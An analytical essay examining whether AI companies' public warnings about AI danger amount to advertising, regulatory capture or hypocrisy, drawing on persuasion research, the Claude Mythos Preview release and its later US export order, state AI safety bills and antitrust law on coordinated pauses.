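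*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), by Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, describes how people respond to attempts to persuade them. Over the years, people learn how advertisers and salespeople work, and they combine this with what they know about the subject and the speaker. When they recognise something as a sales tactic, they interpret it differently, so they no longer take a shop assistant's compliment as a compliment. The paper offered a theory without experiments, but others soon tested it. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani published experiments in 2000 in which a salesperson flattered a customer. When the ulterior motive was obvious, both customers and onlookers were suspicious. When it was less obvious, customers who were busy shopping found the salesperson more sincere than onlookers did. Suspicion takes attention, which may be one reason why commentators, who are paid to think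 about motives, seem to suspect AI companies of marketing more often than the public does.

The experiments most relevant to AI companies are in Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier's *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (2003). Participants read about a company's socially useful campaign. Forehand and Grier varied whether the company said it was acting only for the public or also for itself, and whether the benefit to the company was easy to notice. People thought worst of the company when the benefit was obvious and the company claimed to be acting only for the public. Much of the harm to its image disappeared if it admitted that it gained too. In a second experiment, scepticism lowered ratings of the company most when participants had to think about its reasons before rating it. Gerdien de Vries and colleagues later found something similar with energy companies (*Sustainability or Profitability?*,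 2015). People suspected greenwashing more when a company gave an environmental reason for its green investments than when it gave an economic one.

If these results carry over to AI companies, people mind a commercial motive less than a company's denial that it has one. An AI company preparing to sell shares might then do better to say openly that its warnings could also help its business. But these studies looked at fairly ordinary good works and mainly measured opinions of the company. Whether AI could escape human control is also a factual question, and people can't settle it by deciding whether they dislike the company.

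### How much a suspected motive should matter

Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 20% chance of being real. She suspects the speaker of advertising, and estimates that he would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 200, and he would warn in 180 of them. He would also give false alarms in 480 of the other 800. So 180 of the 660 warnings would be true, and hearing one should raise her belief from 20% to about 27%.

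A more careful speaker also warns 90% of the time when the danger is real, but only 10% of the time when it isn't. The 800 safe cases then produce 80 false alarms, so 180 of 260 warnings are true and her belief should rise to about 69%. The two speakers use the same words and are equally likely to warn of a real danger, differing only in how often they give false warnings.

Even the suspect speaker's warning raises the listener's estimate of the chance of danger slightly above 20%. If he would warn equally often whether or not there was danger, her estimate should stay at 20%. It should fall below 20% only if she thinks he is more likely to warn when there is no danger, which is an odd thing to believe about anyone. People who go from "he would say that" to "so it isn't dangerous" are mistakenly treating his warning as evidence of safety.

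The calculation does not depend on whether the speaker is sincere. An honest worrier who raises the alarm in 60% of safe cases is exactly as uninformative as a cynic who does the same. A listener who proves that Amodei means every word has therefore learned less than she might think, because she still needs to know how often people like him are wrong.

She can also set aside the question of his motives and consult an outside expert. Suppose this expert warns 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it is not. If the expert also warns, her belief that the danger is real rises from 27% to about 53%, provided the expert reached that conclusion independently of the company.

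### Claude Mythos

The strongest case for the advertising theory came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic wrote that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and warned that the consequences could be severe once such abilities spread. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* lists some of them, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another that had gone undetected through five million automated tests of a widely used video program.

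Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos for defence under a scheme called Project Glasswing. About 40 had access at first, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, and about 150 had it from 2 June, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The danger was the selling point, since anyone who believed the warning had a reason to want access, and Anthropic decided who got it.

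Altman made this complaint about Mythos on the podcast *Core Memory*. "It is clearly incredible marketing", he said, to tell people that you have built a bomb and will sell them a shelter for $100 million, but only if you choose them as a customer (Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). Accounts of the June proposal, such as Fudan's, also include the remark, but he made it before the proposal. He granted that some of the safety concerns were real, but also objected that fear helps a company argue that it alone should control AI.

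The bomb shelter joke describes the deal only roughly. Anthropic did mention $100 million, but as free usage credits for the participants. The list price was $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends to the model and $125 per million that the model produces. A critic could call the credits free samples, but they came to only about a third of one per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was running at about $30 billion in April, according to the technology analyst Evans (2026). Keeping the model from everyone else presumably cost more in lost sales, though nobody outside the company knows how much.

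Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, called the reaction to Mythos "drama" and said that smaller or cheaper models could get similar results (Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) could check part of the claim about similar results because it had run hacking tests on AI models since 2023 and had early access to Mythos.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving fast. One of the two kinds of test it used was capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level ones, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. It solved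 more than 85% of the easier "apprentice" tasks, but other companies' models and an older Claude did about as well, as UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* points out. This supports LeCun's point about isolated tasks.

The other kind of test was a whole attack on a simulated company network. One simulation, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, and Mythos completed all of them. When AI Security Institute staff later tested a newer version of Mythos, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and the gap between the two models could easily be due to chance with so few attempts. Anthropic had predicted that such abilities would soon spread, and they did. That supports its warning, but it also makes Mythos less exceptional,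 which doesn't help to advertise it.

According to The Decoder, the institute cautioned that its simulated networks had no active defenders or security software, and that nothing happened when the model did something that would have set off an alarm on a real network. The tests therefore could not show whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. They also did not verify Anthropic's count of thousands of flaws.

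AISI's results are strong evidence against the view that Anthropic made the danger up. But they don't explain why Anthropic announced it as it did, and a government report confirming that a model is unusually good at hacking is better publicity than any advertisement. The restriction also may not have worked very well. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an unauthorised group got into Mythos through a contractor's access on the day of the announcement. Such a failure in a safety measure is embarrassing, but even if Anthropic was careless, that doesn't show its warning was insincere.

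Critics of these warnings have interests of their own, so dismissing claims because of the speaker's motive would rule out almost everyone in the debate. Altman was selling a competing model, and LeCun runs an AI company. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who has attacked Anthropic's safety advocacy since 2025, mainly accuses it of regulatory capture, and he wants lighter regulation. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the idea that AI warnings are a paid influence campaign, but concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings.

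### Three days after the filing

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic confidentially filed draft paperwork for a stock-market listing. It had raised $65 billion the week before at a valuation of $965 billion, more than OpenAI's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). On 4 June it published "When AI Builds Itself", in which it asked for the means to slow or pause AI development.

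Many people found the timing suspicious. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that observers wondered whether the paper was partly meant to stir up hype before the listing. The technology analyst Rob Enderle, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), was sure that Anthropic was "hyping its capabilities to investors". He thought the reported productivity gains were probably genuine, so he was accusing Anthropic of advertising with true claims. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University quoted by Scientific American, did not think the paper was "a genuine call to slow down" and expected Amodei to keep going at full speed.

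The paper's contents give this suspicion some support. As Fudan's analysts point out, the figures used to show the risk approaching also showed investors how advanced Anthropic was. But a company can hardly argue that AI is speeding up AI development without saying how good its own AI is at the work. Anthropic also cited measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, which suggest that the length of the tasks AI can complete is doubling about every four months. That figure covers the whole field, so it does little to advertise one company.

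The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic had issued prominent warnings in January and April, and in early May its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at about 60%. With warnings this frequent, one was likely to come close to the filing whatever its date. The investors in the $65 billion round had already made their decision. American securities law also limits how a company may promote itself while preparing to sell shares, so an obvious sales pitch that week would have carried some legal risk. A better test, which nobody seems to have published, would be whether Anthropic's warnings become stronger or more frequent before it raises money than at other times.

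The public share documents followed in late October, and the listing came around 19 November. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that the documents showed how Anthropic's message to investors differs from its other rhetoric. If the warnings were meant to frighten investors, the two messages would probably match closely.

Saying that AI is dangerous may help sell it, but asking people to build less of it threatens the income of everyone who supplies the industry. According to *On the sincerity of AI bosses* (Doctorow, 2026), the head of the chipmaker Nvidia started describing his chips as equipment for ordinary cloud software once his best customers were calling for a slowdown. He profits as much as anyone from the belief that AI is powerful, yet he evidently did not regard those calls as free advertising.

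### Alexander's reply

Alexander, who rejects every theory on which the companies are warning for gain, gave three arguments in October.

One argument against treating the warnings as advertising is that experts with nothing to sell share the concern. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented at major conferences, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted safety research to have more priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023. LeCun, who is not worried, runs a $3 billion company.

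Alexander also cites people who left AI companies. Paul Christiano quit OpenAI in 2021 to found a research non-profit, and later put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo quit in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

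This is his strongest argument. Like the outside expert in the worked example, it supplies a warning that no sales motive explains. Hinton is less of an outsider than Alexander suggests, though, because he worked at Google for a decade before he resigned. The survey also has a weakness, since researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. About 15% of those invited responded to the previous year's survey, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave extinction or an equally bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Still, even a much lower percentage would mean that many academics share the fear.

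The experts confirm the general danger, but not each company's particular claims. An academic who gives extinction a 10% chance has not said that Anthropic's model was too dangerous to release in April, or that AI may build its own successor within two years. Some independent experts openly doubt the second claim. According to Fudan, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called the June paper a "bait and switch" because its evidence concerned programming tools that people still supervise. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote of a "hype train".

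Alexander's second argument is that the leaders were worried before they had companies to promote. Besides the 2013 debate, he quotes a podcast from July 2017, when OpenAI's safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano. He also says that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly responded to Hedley's plan for a coalition of labs by repeatedly asking how the company would raise more money and win. Brockman apparently did not see warnings as an obvious way to raise money.

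Amodei's long record clears him of cynicism, but it also makes him look a bit more like the honest worrier with a high rate of false alarms. Someone who has been warning since 2013, through years when AI could barely hold a conversation, might go on warning whatever happened, and listeners would then learn very little from his warnings. However, Amodei saw little point in a slowdown in 2023 and asked for one in 2026, citing new evidence. That change is more informative than steady worry.

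Alexander's third argument is that these plots, if real, "would be incredibly dumb". A company that frightens people invites regulation, lawsuits and public anger, when it could advertise its products in the usual way. The argument depends on commercial facts, some of which emerged in 2026.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, more directly tests the theory that talk of extinction is meant to distract from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, people who read about catastrophic risks worried more about catastrophe, but no less about problems such as bias and misinformation. A company could still be trying to distract people, but these results suggest that it would not succeed.

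### Whether alarm has paid

The clearest harm to Anthropic came eight days after the June paper. On Friday 12 June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Amodei a letter ordering Anthropic to suspend exports of its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and to stop foreign nationals from using them (Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), citing Reuters). The ban on foreign nationals applied inside the United States too, even to Anthropic's own employees. To ensure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, three days after they went on sale.

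A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so the government's reasons are known mostly at second hand. Officials reportedly feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services would get hold of the models and use them for cyberattacks. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the letter came after Andy Jassy raised concerns with the White House. Jassy heads Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. What the jailbreak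 amounted to is disputed, according to *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* (Duque, 2026).

Stan wrote that no other AI company has had its warnings "turned against it quite so brutally". That may be right, but the evidence is circumstantial. The government's fear did closely resemble the one Anthropic had been describing since April, and the administration had promised a light touch on AI less than two weeks earlier. But the reported trigger was a jailbreak, and Anthropic was already on bad terms with Washington. In February it had refused to drop its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic might have received the same letter even if it had never warned of catastrophe.

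Anthropic did not get what it had asked for either. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. Albergotti (2026) remarked in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the pause safety experts had wanted may have arrived, but from the White House. It applied only to Anthropic and lasted about three weeks, while competitors carried on. It frustrated customers in cybersecurity and technology just as Anthropic was hoping to offer the technology to more businesses (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026).

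Anthropic grew very fast while it was warning about the dangers of AI. Evans gives its annualised revenue as $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in April and more than $47 billion in May, a fivefold increase in about five months. The warnings evidently did not ruin the business. But Evans's first explanation for the growth is that AI agents for programming really work, which would attract customers without any warnings. Most of the customers behind those figures could not use Mythos. OpenAI, which had warned less, had apparently passed $30 billion, although the two companies count revenue differently.

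So Alexander's third argument only partly succeeds. Anthropic's warnings may have contributed to a costly government order, and it is hard to identify a sale that they produced. But three weeks without two models is minor compared with that growth, and nobody planning a publicity campaign in April could have foreseen the letter. The supposed plot could therefore have been a sensible gamble even if it turned out badly. To show that it was stupid, Alexander would need to know how much business the warnings bring in, and neither side gives that figure.

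### Sincere and useful at once

Doctorow, a fierce critic of the industry, argues that warnings about AI can be both sincere and profitable, though both sides often assume they must be one or the other. He describes the case made by the writer Cal Newport, who thinks that AI executives are truly terrified and points to their long record of words and deeds. Doctorow accepts that some believe their warnings, but he thinks they share their boardrooms with cynics who repeat the warnings because they persuade employers to replace workers with AI. In his view, each group believes it is using the other. He names no such cynic and offers no evidence about who thinks what, but he could be right.

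Warnings could also work as advertising when the people giving them are sincere. Many people worried about superintelligence in 2013, and the ones who now run large AI companies are those whose worries were compatible with attracting engineers, investors and customers. If buyers take talk of danger as a sign of diligence, as Gioino thinks corporate buyers do with Anthropic, a worried founder will prosper without having to pretend.

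In 2013, Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope found a small-scale example of warnings working as advertising. They showed people advertisements for products such as cigarettes and artificial sweeteners, with or without an accurate warning about side effects. The warning put people off when they were deciding about the near future. When the product was some time away, the warning made the advertisements more effective, including those for cigarettes, apparently because people trusted an advertiser who mentioned the risks.

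## Calls for regulation taken as protection from competitors

Many critics think that frontier AI companies ask for regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors more than it would hurt them. This accusation of regulatory capture is easier to test than the advertising theory, because anyone can read a bill to see whom it would bind, and companies often say publicly which bills they support.

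### How a rule can help the firms it binds

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described one way to do this in a 1983 paper, "Raising Rivals' Costs". A firm can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Those competitors have to charge more or sell less, and the firm can take their customers or raise its own prices.

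Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a firm with $5 billion and half the revenue of a firm with $10 million. But if the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the small firm pays nothing, and the heaviest burden, about 1% of revenue, falls on firms just above the threshold. An exemption can therefore turn a barrier against small firms into a slight advantage for them.

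Some rules protect established firms regardless of what compliance costs. An agency that issues licences can refuse or delay newcomers. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) notes that the US Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airlines in 40 years. Limits on open models, which anyone can download and run, could remove competitors that charge nothing. Developers cannot withdraw an open model once people have copied it, so a law requiring them to be able to do so would in effect ban open release.

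Companies can also gain by influencing the tests. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the Internet Governance Project. If developers advise on a classified test, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it favours anyone.

Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 why rules that protect companies from competitors can attract support on moral grounds. Baptists backed laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers benefited because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morals. In the AI version of "bootleggers and Baptists", safety researchers are the Baptists and the large companies are the bootleggers, though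 someone like Amodei could be both.

In Yandle's story, the Baptists might be right about alcohol even though bootleggers profit from the law. Similarly, the world might need an AI law that Anthropic would profit from.

### The charge since 2023

The charge that AI companies seek regulation to protect themselves from competitors became prominent after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He proposed an agency that would grant and revoke licences for AI development above a certain level of capability. He said new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects, but critics noted that the head of the leading company was asking the government to require licences. The next month, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften their AI law. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring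 government approval before release would be disastrous.

Anthropic became the main target in October 2025. Its co-founder Jack Clark had published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). California had enacted an AI safety law with Anthropic's support about two weeks earlier.

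Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a rebuttal, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei argued that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a fair point about the thousands of firms that build products on Claude, but it does not cover the few that train competing models.

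By June 2026 the accusation that AI companies seek regulation to protect themselves from competitors was so familiar that Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted it on the day Amodei proposed mandatory testing. His September essay then drew criticism of this kind from several sides. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic Armageddon*, said that his fears "conveniently crush his competition". A conservative column in The Patriot Post, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". On the left, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supported regulation but opposed leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

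Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, gives one of the fullest versions of this argument. He accepts that AI agents are a real security problem, but objects that Anthropic builds the most capable model it can, publishes a report on how dangerous such models are, and then demands audits and pacing "that only a handful of labs can afford". He adds that Anthropic's lobbying in the first half of 2026 exceeded its total for all of 2025. Trent also points out that a $100 million training run is trivial for Anthropic and ruinous for a start-up, and that legislators wrote New York's law and similar bills around such thresholds. But these thresholds mostly help start-ups, because a firm that cannot afford such a run falls outside the law.

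### Whom the state laws bind

State legislation provides the best record of what the companies wanted, because it forced them to take positions on actual text.

| Bill | Who bears the main duties | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Sought amendments, then gave hedged support | Opposed |
| California SB 53 (2025, enacted) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Endorsed | Asked California to accept federal or European commitments instead |
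| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Welcomed the signed version | Welcomed the signed version |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026, enacted) | Large frontier developers | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal (2026) | Large AI developers | Apparently in favour | Apparently against |

SB 1047 fits the capture theory badly. It was the strictest of the California bills, so a company that wanted regulation to hold back its competitors should have welcomed it. OpenAI opposed it and said that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to stop the attorney general from suing before any harm had occurred, and the legislators largely agreed. A firm that planned to capture the agency would have had little reason to oppose its creation. After the changes,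 Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that Anthropic was not certain. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* accuses Anthropic of having "waffled". That criticism is reasonable, but it is close to the opposite of Sacks's, since the complaint is that Anthropic resisted regulation.

Sacks was probably most concerned about SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the law's main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The law penalises companies that fail to follow their own published plan, but it does not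 set a safety standard that a model must meet.

Legislators narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed the independent audits that would have been required from 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The higher threshold is the most relevant change to the capture charge because it exempted more small firms. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the latest amendments, while several technology trade groups still opposed it or wanted further changes. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger law and was "not the limiting factor" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The committee's list of supporters and opponents is consistent with his account, though it does not record what Anthropic said in private.

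In the summer of 2026, Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost, and that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's lower threshold. He slightly overstated the SB 53 exemption. A start-up with little revenue that trains a model above the law's computing threshold must still publish a short report on it, notify the state of serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Complying costs little compared with the training run, which probably cost around $100 million at that scale when the law passed.

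Anthropic may still be raising costs for its large competitors. It told reporters that it already did much of what SB 53 requires. Amodei said that if Anthropic could test its models while growing fast, "the other large companies in the space" could do so too (KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). A law that requires what one company already does costs that company less than it costs its competitors. But the companies that had to catch up were OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which can easily afford to publish safety plans. Amodei uses "race to the top" to describe getting competitors to adopt the same safety practices, so Anthropic's behaviour fits both his explanation and the critics'.

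The later state proposals are more demanding. Illinois requires outside audits, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it in May (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The Massachusetts proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, and it put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI (The Information, *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*). If Anthropic wanted to burden competitors with compliance costs, this bill would do that better than SB 53. But those competitors would still be other very large companies, and Anthropic would have to pay for evaluators too.

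Political spending shows a similar split. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has personally been a major donor to Leading the Future, which opposes state AI laws and campaigned against the sponsor of New York's. These opposing donations make it hard to believe that the two companies are working together to eliminate start-ups through regulation.

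### The bill Anthropic drafted

In October 2026 the press obtained a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the hostile reaction put the company on the defensive. Critics mostly objected that the bill was too lenient on Anthropic.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026)). It would also override parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, thought some of the draft's wording was meant to stop states from blocking dangerous models.

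Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the risk threshold came directly from California law (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The numbers do match those in the California law, SB 53, but there they define the risks that a company must assess and write about, while in Anthropic's draft they set a minimum level of danger before the government may intervene. The draft also requires the danger to be imminent, and proving that to a court is much harder than asking a company to consider a possible disaster.

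Cimino wanted courts to guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. Anthropic had recently experienced such a power through the June export order. Mowshowitz answered that the government needs to be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue afterwards, because some AI accidents might be irreversible. He also pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it. The draft thus gives some support to the old worry about who writes the tests.

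Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. In his November essay, he proposed that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies that obey the law could still be sued for harm (quoted by Mowshowitz). These positions leave Anthropic more exposed than the draft did. But they came after the leak, and the MisAnthropic Statement, a petition published before Anthropic's stock-market listing, accused the company of retreating on regulation.

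### An agreement to slow down

A coordinated slowdown could protect the leading companies even if it cost start-ups nothing. Suppose one company's models score 100 on some scale of ability, a follower's score 90, and both improve by 10 points a year. The follower is a year behind. If both halve their speed, the gap is still 10 points, but the follower is now two years behind. If only the leader halves its speed, the follower catches up in two years.

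In his reply to Baker, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred version would slow the best models without constraining companies that are catching up, which "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs". In September, however, he promised frontier developers more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The statements are compatible if he meant that the leaders would keep their positions relative to one another while outsiders gained on all of them. In that case the plan would still reduce competition among the leaders, who have most of the market. Karpf notes that Anthropic had by then been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

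American cigarette companies made a comparable request in 1969. None of them wanted to stop advertising on television and radio alone, so they offered to stop together if Congress gave them an antitrust exemption. Congress instead banned the advertisements from January 1971. Health campaigners had wanted the ban, and it saved the companies a great deal of money. The economist Woodrow Eckard later found signs that competition between cigarette brands had weakened. The health argument for the ban was sound even though the companies profited from it.

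Whatever their motives, AI companies face a legal obstacle to agreeing among themselves to pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the harms and benefits of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. A pact to stop developing and releasing models looks like an agreement to limit output.

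The legal risk grows with the strength of the pact. A company that pauses on its own breaks no antitrust rule. Companies could each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would test their models and order pauses. Felstead thinks they could defend this more easily than a direct agreement. A formal pact with verification and penalties would work best, but those features would help a prosecutor prove that competitors had agreed to restrict output. The companies could not rely on safety as a defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might treat a catastrophic risk from AI differently, but the companies would find out only after years of litigation, and they might have to pay triple damages.

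In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Felstead's analysis suggests this is too harsh, because the legal obstacle is real and he identified it before Amodei's essay. His longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), argues that fear of antitrust law may deter even cooperation that clearly improves safety, such as joint testing. But he also rejects a general exemption, which could be used to hide ordinary collusion. He would prefer a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since companies that obey it would not be conspiring.

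An exemption would let the companies decide how fast everyone develops AI, whereas a statute would leave that decision to Congress, although the companies would certainly lobby it. This difference matters more than whether the executives are sincere. Between September and November, Amodei's proposals moved from agreements towards legislation.

### Which versions survive

The laws Anthropic has supported exempt small firms from their main requirements, which contradicts the claim that it uses regulation to crush start-ups. The most important exemption was widened before Anthropic endorsed the bill containing it. OpenAI's 2023 licensing proposal could have kept newcomers out, but Altman abandoned the idea, and the company has since resisted several stricter rules.

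The charge is stronger when the competitors are Chinese. Amodei wants tighter controls on the export of advanced chips, and Mowshowitz lists three bills on the subject that he supports. These would hold back Chinese developers, who also publish many of the best open models. Amodei says openly that he wants democracies to stay ahead, but the policy would also protect Anthropic's business. He told Baker that he supports testing open models in general as they approach the frontier. Open models cannot be recalled after release, so whether testing would amount to a ban depends on what the tests require.

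Anthropic's draft bill supports a different accusation, that a company helping to write its own rules will make them easy to meet. A coordinated slowdown raises a more serious concern, because it could preserve the leading companies' positions even if they all sincerely wanted it for safety. Nobody has yet written detailed rules for a slowdown, so neither critics nor Amodei can show whether it would have this effect.

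The critics also disagree about the remedy. Sacks uses the charge of regulatory capture to argue for less regulation, while Noah uses it to argue for regulation that the companies do not control. If the danger is real, Sacks's remedy would leave the same companies managing it under fewer rules. Anthropic would get little protection from a bill that let the government choose the evaluators, slowed only the leading models and left everyone else free to catch up. Its response to such a bill would therefore be better evidence of its motives than another essay from the company.

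## Warning of a danger while building it

Hypocrisy is the easiest charge to bring against an AI company that warns about AI, because critics don't have to guess at its motives or read proposed legislation. Anthropic tells the public that AI might escape human control while selling some of the most capable AI in the world. It is less obvious what this proves, since people who break their own rules can still be right about those rules.

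### Why people mind hypocrisy

Most people think worse of someone who condemns a vice and practises it than of someone who practises it quietly, even though the first person has at least given good advice. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that condemnation works as a signal. When a student condemns cheating, others assume that she does not cheat and think better of her. If she does cheat, she has won their good opinion by deceiving them.

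The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five studies that tested this idea. In the first, 619 people read about misconduct such as cheating in a take-home chemistry exam. They found a character who condemned it more trustworthy and likeable, but only if they knew nothing about how that character behaved. In the second, condemning an act improved a character's reputation more than saying outright "I don't do that". In the third, participants thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music and condemned the practice than of someone who did it but denied it.

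The fourth study is the most relevant to AI companies. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted that they sometimes did it too. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the final study, confessing to a different, equally serious offence did not make participants more lenient, so a confession apparently helps only when it corrects the false impression that the speaker doesn't do what they condemn.

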